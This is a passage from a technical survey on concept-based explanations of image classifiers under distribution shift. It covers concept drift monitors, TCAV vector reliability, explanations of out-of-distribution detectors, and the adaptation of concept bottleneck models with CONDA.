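These experiments also favoured CBSD because its concepts covered every property the generator could vary. Nobody has a full list of such properties for photographs of birds. CBSD also tests each concept separately, so it would miss the complete swap of backgrounds described earlier.

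### Concepts from words

CBSD needs concept labels for thousands of source images. Text can replace them for CLIP, but the activations of most image classifiers share no space with text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple linear map can often supply the missing link. They ran ImageNet training images through both an ordinary vision model and CLIP, then chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

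‖Wφ(x) + b − CLIP(x)‖²

Here φ(x) denotes the ordinary model's activations and CLIP(x) those of CLIP's image encoder. After this one-time step, an analyst can type "indoors", pass it through CLIP's text encoder, and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and any image's mapped activations. That similarity is the concept score, and the analyst only has to type another phrase to add another concept.

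These scores vary in quality. On a dataset with labels for 28 attributes, they predicted whether an image had an attribute with an average AUC of 0.8. The models were good at recognising colours, in most cases better than CLIP, but most did only slightly better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ImageNet may never have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, in which case no rewording of "a photo of the digit 7" would produce a useful concept vector.

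To diagnose a shift, they compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes on which ImageNet models perform poorly. The scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet, and a KS test confirmed the difference. They propose that a model's owner keep a bank of concepts, track their scores on incoming data, and automatically flag any concept whose scores shift significantly. This resembles Kim and colleagues' proposed alert based on TCAV scores, but it monitors the presence of concepts rather than the model's sensitivity to them.

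The ObjectNet result is more a demonstration than a test, because Moayeri and colleagues already knew where the photographs came from. They also did not show that being indoors caused the models' errors. A harder test would have been to rank "indoors" among hundreds of other concepts.

Significance alone would not produce a useful ranking. With 50,000 images in each set, a KS statistic can be significant at the 5% level even when it is below 0.01, so almost any concept could pass. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An owner with a lot of data should therefore set a minimum size for a change as well as a significance level.

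Some evidence suggests that concept scores can follow gradual changes. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracked the share of yellow cars and convertibles from year to year in a collection of car photographs. For each concept, it selected the five components of a CLIP model whose directions best matched the word and measured their contribution to the model's output. The scores broadly followed the true yearly shares, with an average correlation of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

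Even an owner who guesses the right concept may not find the right words for it. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated streams of bird photographs in which the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. They told one monitor the correct change in advance by giving it the direction in CLIP's space from "a photo of a bird" to "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill" (or a white crown). This monitor did fairly well on yellow bills, but on white crowns it was much slower than monitors that learned what to look for from the incoming photographs. It was also slow on restaurant reviews that began to mention ambiance more often, although its text described exactly that change.

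Continuous monitoring also requires many tests. A 5% test run every week on only one concept will give a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, even if nothing changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore set their monitors by the average number of observations before a false alarm.

### Explaining why a detector rejects an image

The tests so far compare whole sets of images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead checks whether each image looks unlike the training data, so that the classifier can abstain. The simplest detector in common use, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is too low. If MSP flags a photograph labelled "dolphin", a user may want to know what is unusual about the photograph.

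Choi, Raghuram and colleagues addressed this question in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2022), two years before their work on adaptive concept bottleneck models. They leave the detector unchanged, learn a set of concept vectors meant to explain its decisions, and use two measures of how well the vectors explain them.

Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance survives if it has access only to the concept scores. A small network g tries to rebuild the activations φ(x) from the scores, and the detector then works with the rebuilt activations. If A is the detector's AUC with the original activations and A′ is the best AUC it can reach with rebuilt ones, then

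detection completeness = (A′ − 0.5) / (A − 0.5)

If a detector's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with the rebuilt activations, the completeness is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75, so the concepts account for three quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing.

Concept separability measures whether accepted and rejected images have visibly different concept scores. Let μ₁ be the average list of scores for accepted images, μ₂ the average for rejected ones, and S the variation within the two groups. Separability is

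(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)

It is large if the averages are far apart compared with the usual differences between images in the same group. Without it, a set of concepts might be complete but useless to a reader, because the bar charts for accepted and rejected images would look alike.

Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 kinds of animals and paired it with five existing detectors. They compared their method with an earlier one that learns concepts from the classifier alone. Their method also trains the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores and to separate accepted from rejected images. The table shows detection completeness when the unfamiliar images were scenes or textures.

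| Detector | Scenes, classifier's concepts | Scenes, new concepts | Textures, classifier's concepts | Textures, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 | 0.618 | 0.945 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |

The classifier's concepts preserved at least 97.7% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A concept bank can therefore describe a model's predictions almost completely and still omit much of what distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. CBSD's shift scores don't reveal this gap, but detection completeness measures it, at least for unfamiliar images the analyst already has.

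The new concepts also make some individual errors easier to understand. For images that the classifier labels "collie", one detector relied most on concepts that Choi and colleagues describe as "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". It wrongly accepted one scene that scored as high on "furry dog skin" as a typical collie. It also wrongly rejected a photograph of a horse, a familiar animal. The classifier had mistaken the horse for a collie, but the photograph's concept scores did not match those of real collies.

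Even when completeness is high, a person may not be able to predict the detector's decisions from the scores, because the network g is nonlinear and can use combinations of up to 100 concepts that no reader would notice. Choi and colleagues did not run a user study. The goals also trade off against each other, since pushing separability too high made the image patches for each concept less alike and thus harder to name.

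Their method also needs unfamiliar images to learn the concepts. They used 30,000 photographs containing none of the 50 animals. Distorted versions of the training images worked about as well for the one detector they tried, with a completeness on scenes of 0.940, compared with 0.943 for the photographs. This is encouraging for owners who cannot collect suitable photographs, but the test images were scenes and textures, which differ from animal photographs far more than images from a slow drift would.

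### Changes that leave the inputs alone

A better concept bank can reduce the number of changes that a monitor misses, but it can't help with a change in P(y given x) that leaves P(x) the same. In the earlier example, labellers start to count kingfishers as waterbirds. If one photograph in ten shows a kingfisher, a classifier that had correctly called them all landbirds immediately loses ten percentage points of accuracy. The photographs haven't changed, so neither have the activations, concept scores or class outputs.

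The argument applies to every monitor that works without labels. Such a monitor computes a function m(x) of the input, and the distribution of m(x) depends only on P(x). If P(x) has not changed, the monitor has nothing to detect, however many images it receives.

A monitor cannot detect a change that leaves its inputs identical, as two recent experiments illustrate. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) combined error estimates for individual photographs into a single warning signal. With 10,000 photographs, the signal detected blur, noise and similar corruptions with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the signal's inputs stayed the same and the AUC was exactly 0.5. Solozobov ran four label-free monitors on records of 1.37 million loans and artificially changed the relation between the applicants' data and the outcomes. This change also left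 the monitors' inputs identical, and none of their readings changed.

In practice, the relation between inputs and labels often changes together with the inputs, and a monitor may then detect the change in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this combined change "mixture drift" and counts it among the detectable kinds. But the monitor would give the same alarm if only the inputs had changed, so the alarm does not show whether the relation changed too.

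Even if P(x) changes, the new inputs alone do not determine the model's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on target data only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave a single possible P(y given x).

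A small example shows why. Let half of the source birds be waterbirds, with 90% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds photographed over water. A classifier that goes only by the background has an error rate of 20%, and 60% of the photographs show water. In the target data, the share with water rises to 78%. There are at least two explanations:

- Under covariate shift, photographs with water have become more common, but each background still goes with the same mix of birds. The error rate rises to about 22%.
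- Under label shift, waterbirds have become more common (80% of all birds), but each kind of bird appears over water as often as before. The error rate falls to 14%.

A concept monitor would show the same increase in "water background" in both cases. The owner needs outside knowledge, for example that it is migration season, to decide whether the classifier has become worse or better.

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must rely on some such assumption. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the source error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is then the estimated target error. Across many benchmark shifts, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In the kingfisher case, however, the estimate would not change, because the classifier would be as confident as before.

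The most direct remedy is to label some of the new data, though the labels may come late. Solozobov notes that finding out whether a payment was fraudulent can take 30 to 180 days, whereas a person can label bird photographs the same day. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that most clearly belong to the target set. This is sensible when the inputs have changed, but it would not help with the kingfishers, because no photograph would stand out. A random sample of 50 would contain about five kingfishers, enough for the owner to notice that the classifier's predictions for them no longer match the labels.

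## Why a concept vector may not carry over to new data

Labelling some new photographs shows whether a classifier is still accurate, but not whether its concept scores still mean the same thing. A concept vector depends on the concept, the network layer and the example images used to define it. If the new photographs differ from those examples, the score for "water background" may change even if just as many of them show water.

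Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined how a concept vector varies with the layer, with other concepts and with the concept's position in the image. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a set of generated images called Elements, which contain small objects of known shape, colour and texture. They defined the Elements classes, so they knew which concepts an accurate network should use. None of these experiments included a distribution shift, so their implications for a drift monitor are inferences.

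### The same concept at two layers

Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer, φ₁(x), into those of a later one, φ₂(x). Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors v₁ and v₂ for one concept consistent if, for every input x,

f(φ₁(x) + v₁) = φ₂(x) + v₂

The researchers prove that adding the "striped" vector v₁ at an earlier layer can have the same effect as adding v₂ at a later one only if f, the function that maps the earlier layer's activations to the later layer's, is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. This is unlikely in a real network. In the ResNet-50, the two effects differed less for "striped" than for random vectors, but a difference remained even when the researchers optimised v₂ to remove it.

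TCAV scores can depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (half the layers show a positive influence and half a negative one) to 1 (all layers agree). The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In a melanoma classifier, the concept "ruler" seemed to raise the melanoma output at one layer and lower it at a later one. The concept classifiers at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was not a reason to prefer one layer's result over the other's.

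Measuring drift at the same layer each time keeps the scores comparable, but the choice of layer may determine whether the monitor reports a shift. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors at different layers represent different components of a concept. If the "striped" vector represents fine texture at an early layer and striped animals at a later one, a batch of photographs of striped shirts might raise only the score at the early layer.

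### Concepts that occur together

A concept vector is entangled with a second concept if images that contain the second concept score higher along the vector than images that do not. Nicolson and colleagues look for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between concept vectors and checking whether it fits what they know about the concepts. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost the same.

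In the dataset version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red. Perfect accuracy does not rule this out, because every red object in that dataset is a triangle, and a network could treat red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Testing the network on red striped squares would have been more informative.

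Entanglement could mislead a drift monitor. Suppose one neuron responds to webbed feet and another to water. The vector for "webbed feet" is (0.8, 0.6), because most of the example photographs also show water. A duck on a lake, with activations (2, 2), scores 2.8. The same duck in a forest, with activations (2, 0), scores 1.6. If new photographs show ducks in forests instead of on lakes, the monitor reports a drop in webbed feet, and the owner may look for a change in species when only the scenery has changed.

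Concepts that exclude each other can also affect each other's scores. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarities between the vectors for such concepts, so a vector for "red" also partly meant "not blue". More blue objects in the new images could then lower the score for red, even if the number of red objects stayed the same.

A concept classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that its vector will carry over to new data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier for "horse" on a ResNet-50's activations and collected 50 photographs without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second classifier using those photographs as its "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained on such mistakes were 74% accurate on average at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary ones. The two vectors for a concept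 had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts from similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. Some of the misclassified photographs may have shown cows or other animals that resemble horses, so the shared features may not all be fields and fences. Even so, good accuracy on source data does not show how the vector will behave when those features no longer appear with the concept.

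### The concept's position in the image

A concept vector is spatially dependent if the concept scores higher in one part of the image than in another. For a convolutional network, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the vector in the same grid as the activations and calculate its length at each position. If the lengths differ widely, the concept score depends more on some parts of the image than on others.

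When the concept examples showed stripes only on the left, the resulting vector was concentrated on the left. It had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles on the left", but the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors.

If most example photographs of water show it along the bottom edge, a monitor might report less water after someone tilts the camera down and the lake moves to the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images may not be enough to fix this. Nicolson and colleagues tried it on "dark borders", black areas at the edges of skin photographs, because the original vector was concentrated at the top. Flipping made the concept classifier more accurate, but the vector was still lopsided.

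### The classifier's direction and the concept's direction

A concept vector can point in the wrong direction even if nothing else tends to occur with the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates images with and without a concept from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. A linear classifier finds the first direction, partly by using distractors, which are signals in the activations unrelated to the concept.

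Pahde and colleagues propose an alternative, the pattern-based vector h. They fit it by predicting the activations from the concept label t, as φ(x) ≈ th + b, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. If t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the least-squares solution for h is the mean activations with the concept minus the mean without it.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the concept adds (1, 0) to their activations. Each neuron also has independent noise with variance 0.1. A distractor, say brightness, adds a random multiple of (0.71, 0.71), where the multiple has mean 0 and variance 1. Brightness is unrelated to the concept, so it averages out when the means are subtracted. With enough images, the pattern-based vector is (1, 0).

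The classifier looks for a weighting (1, w) of the two neurons that separates the groups as clearly as possible. The concept does not affect the second neuron, so the distance between the group means is 1 for any w. The best w is therefore the one that minimises the variance within each group:

variance = 0.1(1 + w²) + 0.5(1 + w)²

The minimum is at w = −0.83. The classifier subtracts most of the second neuron's activation because this cancels most of the effect of brightness. Its unit vector is (0.77, −0.64), about 40° away from the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines, the usual methods for finding concept vectors, both tend towards such a direction.

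This is a problem for TCAV. If a network's output depends only on the second neuron, its gradient is (0, 1) and the concept has no effect on it. But the classifier's vector gives a sensitivity of −0.64 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 and the concept seems to always lower the output. The pattern-based vector correctly gives a sensitivity of zero.

For a drift monitor, which tracks concept scores, the better choice is less clear. The table shows how three changes would affect the score along each vector.

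| Change in the images | Change in activations | Classifier's vector | Pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept appears | (1, 0) | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| Brightness rises as it did in the source data | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| A new camera affects only the second neuron | (0, 1) | −0.64 | 0 |

The classifier's vector is almost insensitive to brightness as long as brightness affects both neurons equally. If a new camera breaks that relation, the vector's correction for brightness causes an error. The pattern-based vector is unaffected by that camera but responds strongly to ordinary changes in brightness. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier-based vectors may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. That advantage could shrink or disappear if a shift changes how distractors such as brightness behave.

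### Correcting shortcuts with each kind of vector

Pahde and colleagues compared concept vectors with a known direction by adding a timestamp to skin photographs, brightening hand X-rays and changing the parts of computer-generated birds. The resulting change in activations gave the true direction for each image. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than classifier-based vectors, but the classifier-based vectors separated the images better.

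They then tested whether a more accurate direction helps remove a shortcut. They trained networks on data in which 1% of melanoma images had a timestamp, or in which 20% of the X-rays from one age group were brighter. After training, they fine-tuned each network with RR-ClArC, which penalises the squared sensitivity (∇h(φ(x)) · c)² to the shortcut's vector c. The table gives accuracy on test images that all had the timestamp or the extra brightness. For the classifier-based vectors, it shows the best of four kinds.

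| Network | Shortcut | No correction | Best classifier-based vector | Pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16 | brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| ResNet50 | brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |
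| Vision transformer | brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |

Putting the shortcut into every test image is a distribution shift, so these results measure how much a poor vector harms performance under shift. However, they measure this for a model that someone corrected with the vector, not for a monitor that uses it. The pattern-based vector had a large advantage in only one case, VGG16 with timestamps. In the others, it ranged from one point worse to five points better. With sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in skin photographs, the two kinds of vector were within a point of each other on all four networks.

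### What the random images contribute

A pattern-based vector is a difference between two averages, which makes its dependence on the example images easy to calculate. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector c as a random quantity, because another sample of images would give a different vector. If the concept images have mean activations μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, and the non-concept images have μ₁ and Σ₁, then

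mean of c = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance of c = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of non-concept and concept images. The result also covers a faster method called FastCAV, which gives the same direction, and approximately covers ridge regression with strong regularisation.

The covariance shows that a large set of random images cannot make up for a very small set of concept images. Delzer and Bender compared ways to correct shortcuts, using some training sets in which only eight images per class broke the correlation. They took both sets of examples for a vector from the same class so that the vector would not partly represent the difference between classes. One set therefore had only eight images, so the vector was probably noisy regardless of the other set's size. The most consistently effective correction in their comparison used no concept vector. It edited images until the model's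 prediction changed, then added to the training data the edited images in which only the shortcut had changed.

For distribution shift, the mean of the non-concept images, μ₁, matters more than the noise in the concept vector c. Using more images reduces the noise, but c still includes −μ₁, which depends on the non-concept images the analyst chose. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice rather arbitrary and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. In the usual procedure, as Wenkmann and Garreau describe it, these images are drawn at random from the training set. Repeating TCAV with hundreds of new random batches therefore averages out the variation between batches, but every batch still represents the source data.

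Suppose one neuron responds to blue and another to green. Water photographs have activations of (3, 0), and all the non-concept photographs show forest, with activations of (0, 3). The vector for "water background" is then (3, −3), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1, so it represents "water rather than forest". Water photographs score 2.1 and forest photographs −2.1. In winter, snowy photographs replace the forest ones. Their activations are (0, 0), so they score 0. The average score rises, and the monitor reports more water although the amount of water has not increased.

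With snowy photographs as the contrast, the vector would be (1, 0). Forest and snow would both score 0, so the arrival of winter would not trigger an alarm. But replacing only the random images can introduce another error. If the water photographs are from summer and the random ones are from winter, the difference between their means includes the difference between the seasons. Ideally, both sets should come from the new conditions, which requires new examples of the concept too.

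Nicolson and colleagues show how much the choice of contrast images can matter. They learned vectors for medical signs in skin photographs, first with random images as the contrast and then with images in which experts had marked the sign as absent. The absent-sign images raised the accuracy of the concept classifiers from 50–65% to 60–75%, but they often made the vectors for opposite signs the most similar to each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because both used the same images without such structures as their contrast. With random images, this pattern disappeared, but the classifiers were hardly better than guessing, so Nicolson and colleagues trust neither set of vectors.

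Schnoor and colleagues also constructed a worst case, using a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. They manipulated a vector so that the sensitivities of chosen classes became mostly positive or mostly negative. This shows that TCAV scores depend strongly on the vector. Because they worked directly with activations, it does not show that an ordinary choice of random images would distort the scores as badly.

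### TCAV scores across skin-lesion datasets

A comparison across real datasets gave a more reassuring result. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained 48 models to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, using 16 network architectures on each of three skin-lesion datasets, BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK. The datasets differed in technical respects such as the imaging equipment.

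They took eight signs from a checklist that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. For each model and sign, they learned 20 concept vectors from a fourth dataset, in which experts had labelled the signs. They then computed every model's TCAV scores on images from all three lesion datasets.

The summary score is the average of the TCAV scores of all signs that point to the same diagnosis. For signs that point away from the class being tested, the average uses 1 minus the TCAV score. An average of 1 means that every sign influences the model in the direction doctors would expect.

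For models trained on the same dataset, the median of this average differed between test datasets by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Some individual models varied more, with the largest difference, 0.238, in a model trained on HAM10000. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that domain shifts leave TCAV explanations largely unaffected.

The scores were stable, but the study does not test whether a vector learned from one dataset suits another. All the vectors for a given model came from the same fourth dataset, and only the images used to compute the gradients changed. Schwinghammer and colleagues also measured the scores just after the last convolutional layer, and the rest of the network may be so close to linear that a TCAV score hardly depends on the images. Averaging could also hide changes, since a rise of 0.3 for one sign would cancel out a fall of 0.3 for another.

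TCAV scores could also stay stable even if the vectors no longer detected the signs. For example, a vector for "irregular streaks" might react to a new camera's lighting while the model's sensitivity along it stays the same. Checking this would require labels for the signs in the new images, and none of the three datasets has them.

Wijaya and colleagues tested concept scores on noisy computer-generated shapes that had concept labels. The scores changed even though the concepts had not. However, these scores came from a whole network trained on the concepts, not from concept vectors.

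## Concept bottleneck models after deployment: how they fail and how they can be adapted

When noise changes a concept score, a drift monitor may raise a false alarm. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the same error can change the prediction, because the model computes the class from the concept scores alone. Choi and colleagues examined this problem in their 2024 work on adaptive concept bottlenecks, later published as *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025). Their method, also called CONDA, is a form of test-time adaptation, meaning it updates a deployed model on unlabelled target images.

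### Unstable scores, misused scores and missing concepts

By Choi and colleagues' definitions, only a concept-level shift changes the distribution of concept scores, and neither it nor a low-level shift changes the distribution of predictions. They list three ways in which a CBM can fail:

- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the picture still shows the same things.
- The scores correctly reflect a new background, but the class weights turn them into a wrong prediction.
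- The concept bank lacks a concept that the model needs in order to classify both source and target images.

Taken literally, the definitions rule out the first two failures. For example, if blur changes the scores, then by definition it was not a low-level shift. The definitions make sense only as descriptions of an ideal model, in which blur doesn't affect the scores and the background doesn't affect the predictions. A real CBM fails to the extent that it departs from this ideal.

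A classifier can score concepts correctly and still give the wrong answer. In the invented example, the classifier correctly scored the concepts in the photograph of a duck in a forest, but missed the duck because it gave "water background" too much weight.

Choi and colleagues consider a concept set complete, with no concepts missing, if some classifier that uses only those concepts has the same distribution of predictions on source and target data. This condition is too weak, because a classifier that always predicts "waterbird" meets it with any set of concepts. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of bird, a classifier that uses only the background also meets it after the backgrounds are completely swapped. It still predicts "waterbird" half the time, but is now wrong about nearly every bird. A more useful condition would require one classifier to be accurate on both source and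 target data. A concept set containing only "water background" fails that condition because a duck on a lake and a sparrow in front of one get the same score. Adding "webbed feet" could distinguish them.

Unstable concept scores can be a problem even before deployment. The concept vectors in a post-hoc CBM usually come from one collection of images, and the model then classifies images from another. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats this difference as a covariate shift, meaning that the two collections contain different pictures, but whether a given picture shows stripes does not depend on the collection. The paper measures how easily a classifier can tell the collections apart and uses this to estimate how unfaithful the concept scores may be.

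Concept predictions may also depend on what surrounds the concept in the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which CBMs still produced values for a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that contained it. A model that infers webbed feet from the presence of a lake would still produce a value for webbed feet when the feet were masked, and its webbed-feet score would fall if the duck were in a forest instead.

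### How much accuracy the shifts cost

Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of CBM, all built on large pretrained networks that stay fixed. The first is the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The second, by Yeh and colleagues, learns concept vectors from the training data, choosing those that make the predictions accurate. The third, by Oikarinen and colleagues, starts from a list of concepts written by the language model GPT-3.

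They compared these with two classifiers that use the same networks without concepts. The zero-shot classifier compares an image's activations with those of a text such as "A photo of [class name]". The linear probe is a linear classifier trained on source activations.

In their version of Waterbirds, every source bird has the usual background for its class and every target bird has the opposite one. In Metashift, the source images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, and the target images show both animals with shelves. CIFAR10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, to small photographs. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, some of them cancerous, and its target images come from a different hospital. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes, first on source data and then on target data.

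| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6% → 61.1% | 97.4% → 54.1% | 97.8% → 32.0% |
| Metashift | 95.7% → 94.7% | 97.3% → 80.4% | 97.9% → 84.5% |
| CIFAR10-C | 91.2% → 66.7% | 93.3% → 84.1% | 92.6% → 82.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 77.7% → 84.6% | 92.1% → 93.7% | 89.1% → 89.7% |

On Waterbirds, the post-hoc CBM was right only 32% of the time, much worse than guessing. A classifier that used only the background would have been wrong about every bird, so the CBM must have picked up something about the birds themselves. It had few useful concepts for this, since its concept bank covered nature, colours and textures but no parts of birds.

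Choi and colleagues conclude that performance drops even more for CBMs than for other classifiers under concept-level shift. This conclusion rests mainly on Waterbirds. On Metashift, all three CBMs did better than the linear probe, although none matched the zero-shot classifier. On Camelyon17, all the classifiers in the table did slightly or considerably better after the shift to a new hospital.

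A later comparison also found no general advantage or disadvantage. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change pictures, either by adding a little noise to the generator's input or by flipping some of the concepts from which it draws the picture. They then counted how often a post-hoc CBM and a standard classifier with the same backbone changed their predictions. On birds, the CBM changed its predictions more often than the standard classifier at every strength tested, but only the difference with five flipped concepts was still significant after a correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset of ten everyday classes, both models were almost perfectly stable.

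The five flipped concepts were drawn from a set of only 15, and a bird with five different attributes may really look like another species, so some of the changed answers could be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of flipped concepts explained the CBM's changed predictions less well than the distance its concept scores had moved, as expected if many of the flipped concepts had little weight in the classification.

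### Adapting to unlabelled images

CONDA receives target images in batches and adapts to each batch before classifying it. The source images are no longer available, but the owner has kept the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class. The method has four steps:

1. Guess a label for each image.
2. Adjust the concept vectors so that the scores resemble those of the guessed class in the source data.
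3. Refit the class weights to the guessed labels.
4. Add a few new concept vectors with weights of their own.

The guesses, or pseudo-labels, come from the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe. If their predictions differ, CONDA uses the more confident one. Choi and colleagues avoid using the CBM's own predictions because the shift may have made them unreliable.

The second step, concept-score alignment, measures how far an image's concept scores Cφ(x) lie from the source scores of class k:

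D(x, k) = (Cφ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (Cφ(x) − μₖ)

Here μₖ and Σₖ are the stored mean and covariance. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance that Chang and colleagues used to detect adversarial images. If ŷ is the pseudo-label, CONDA changes C to reduce the batch average of

log [D(x, ŷ) / average of D(x, k) over the other classes]

plus a penalty λ‖C − Cₛ‖², which keeps the vectors close to the source bank Cₛ.

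If noise lowers the water score of a duck on a lake from 3 to 1, alignment correctly pushes it back towards 3. But alignment can do harm when the background really has changed. Suppose the average source scores for webbed feet and water are (2, 3) for waterbirds and (0, −3) for landbirds, and the scores are uncorrelated with variance 1. A duck in a forest scores (2, −3), so its squared distance D is 36 from the waterbird average and 4 from the landbird average. If the pseudo-label is correctly "waterbird", the loss is log(36/4) = 2.2. The simplest way to reduce it is to turn the water vector until a forest duck scores high on "water background". This may improve the prediction, but the score would no longer measure whether the background is water.

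In the third step, CONDA keeps the concept vectors fixed and refits W and b to the pseudo-labels, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. For the ducks in forests, weights of 1 and −2 would give an output of 2 + 6 = 8. Weights of 3 and 0 would also classify them correctly, and would still do so if the ducks returned to the lake. But if every target waterbird is on land, both solutions fit the labels equally well.

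The last step adds what Choi and colleagues call a residual concept bottleneck:

class outputs = W C φ(x) + b + W̃ C̃ φ(x) + b̃

The rows of C̃ are new concept vectors, usually five, initialized at random. CONDA trains them together with their weights W̃ to fit the pseudo-labels. The training objective penalizes overlap between the new vectors and the existing ones, and among the new vectors themselves. It also rewards vectors along which some images in the batch score especially high, because such groups of images are easier for a person to interpret.

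On Waterbirds, Choi and colleagues named three of the five new vectors "feathers", "wings" and "beak", concepts the original bank lacked. To name a vector, they compare its scores over the target images with CLIP's similarity between the same images and each word in a list, and accept the best word if the cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers is above 0.8. The result is encouraging, but they built the word list by looking up "bird", "water" and "land" in ConceptNet, so parts of birds were among the likely answers. The threshold may also be lenient, because CLIP's similarities are typically all positive and vary little between images, so a vector with fairly constant positive scores would match almost any word.

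### Gains, losses and the quality of the guesses

The next table gives average accuracy on target data before and after adaptation.

| Dataset | Post-hoc CBM | CBM of Yeh et al. | CBM of Oikarinen et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.0% → 60.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% | 46.2% → 62.7% |
| Metashift | 84.5% → 93.7% | 90.5% → 93.8% | 83.7% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR10-C | 82.6% → 84.4% | 89.8% → 85.1% | 81.2% → 84.6% |
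| CIFAR100-C | 51.5% → 53.9% | 72.3% → 70.8% | 52.2% → 54.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.7% → 91.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% | 91.8% → 93.2% |

CONDA helped in 12 of the 15 cases, with a large gain of almost 29 points on Waterbirds. But the adapted post-hoc CBM was still slightly less accurate than the zero-shot classifier, which was right 61.1% of the time without adaptation.

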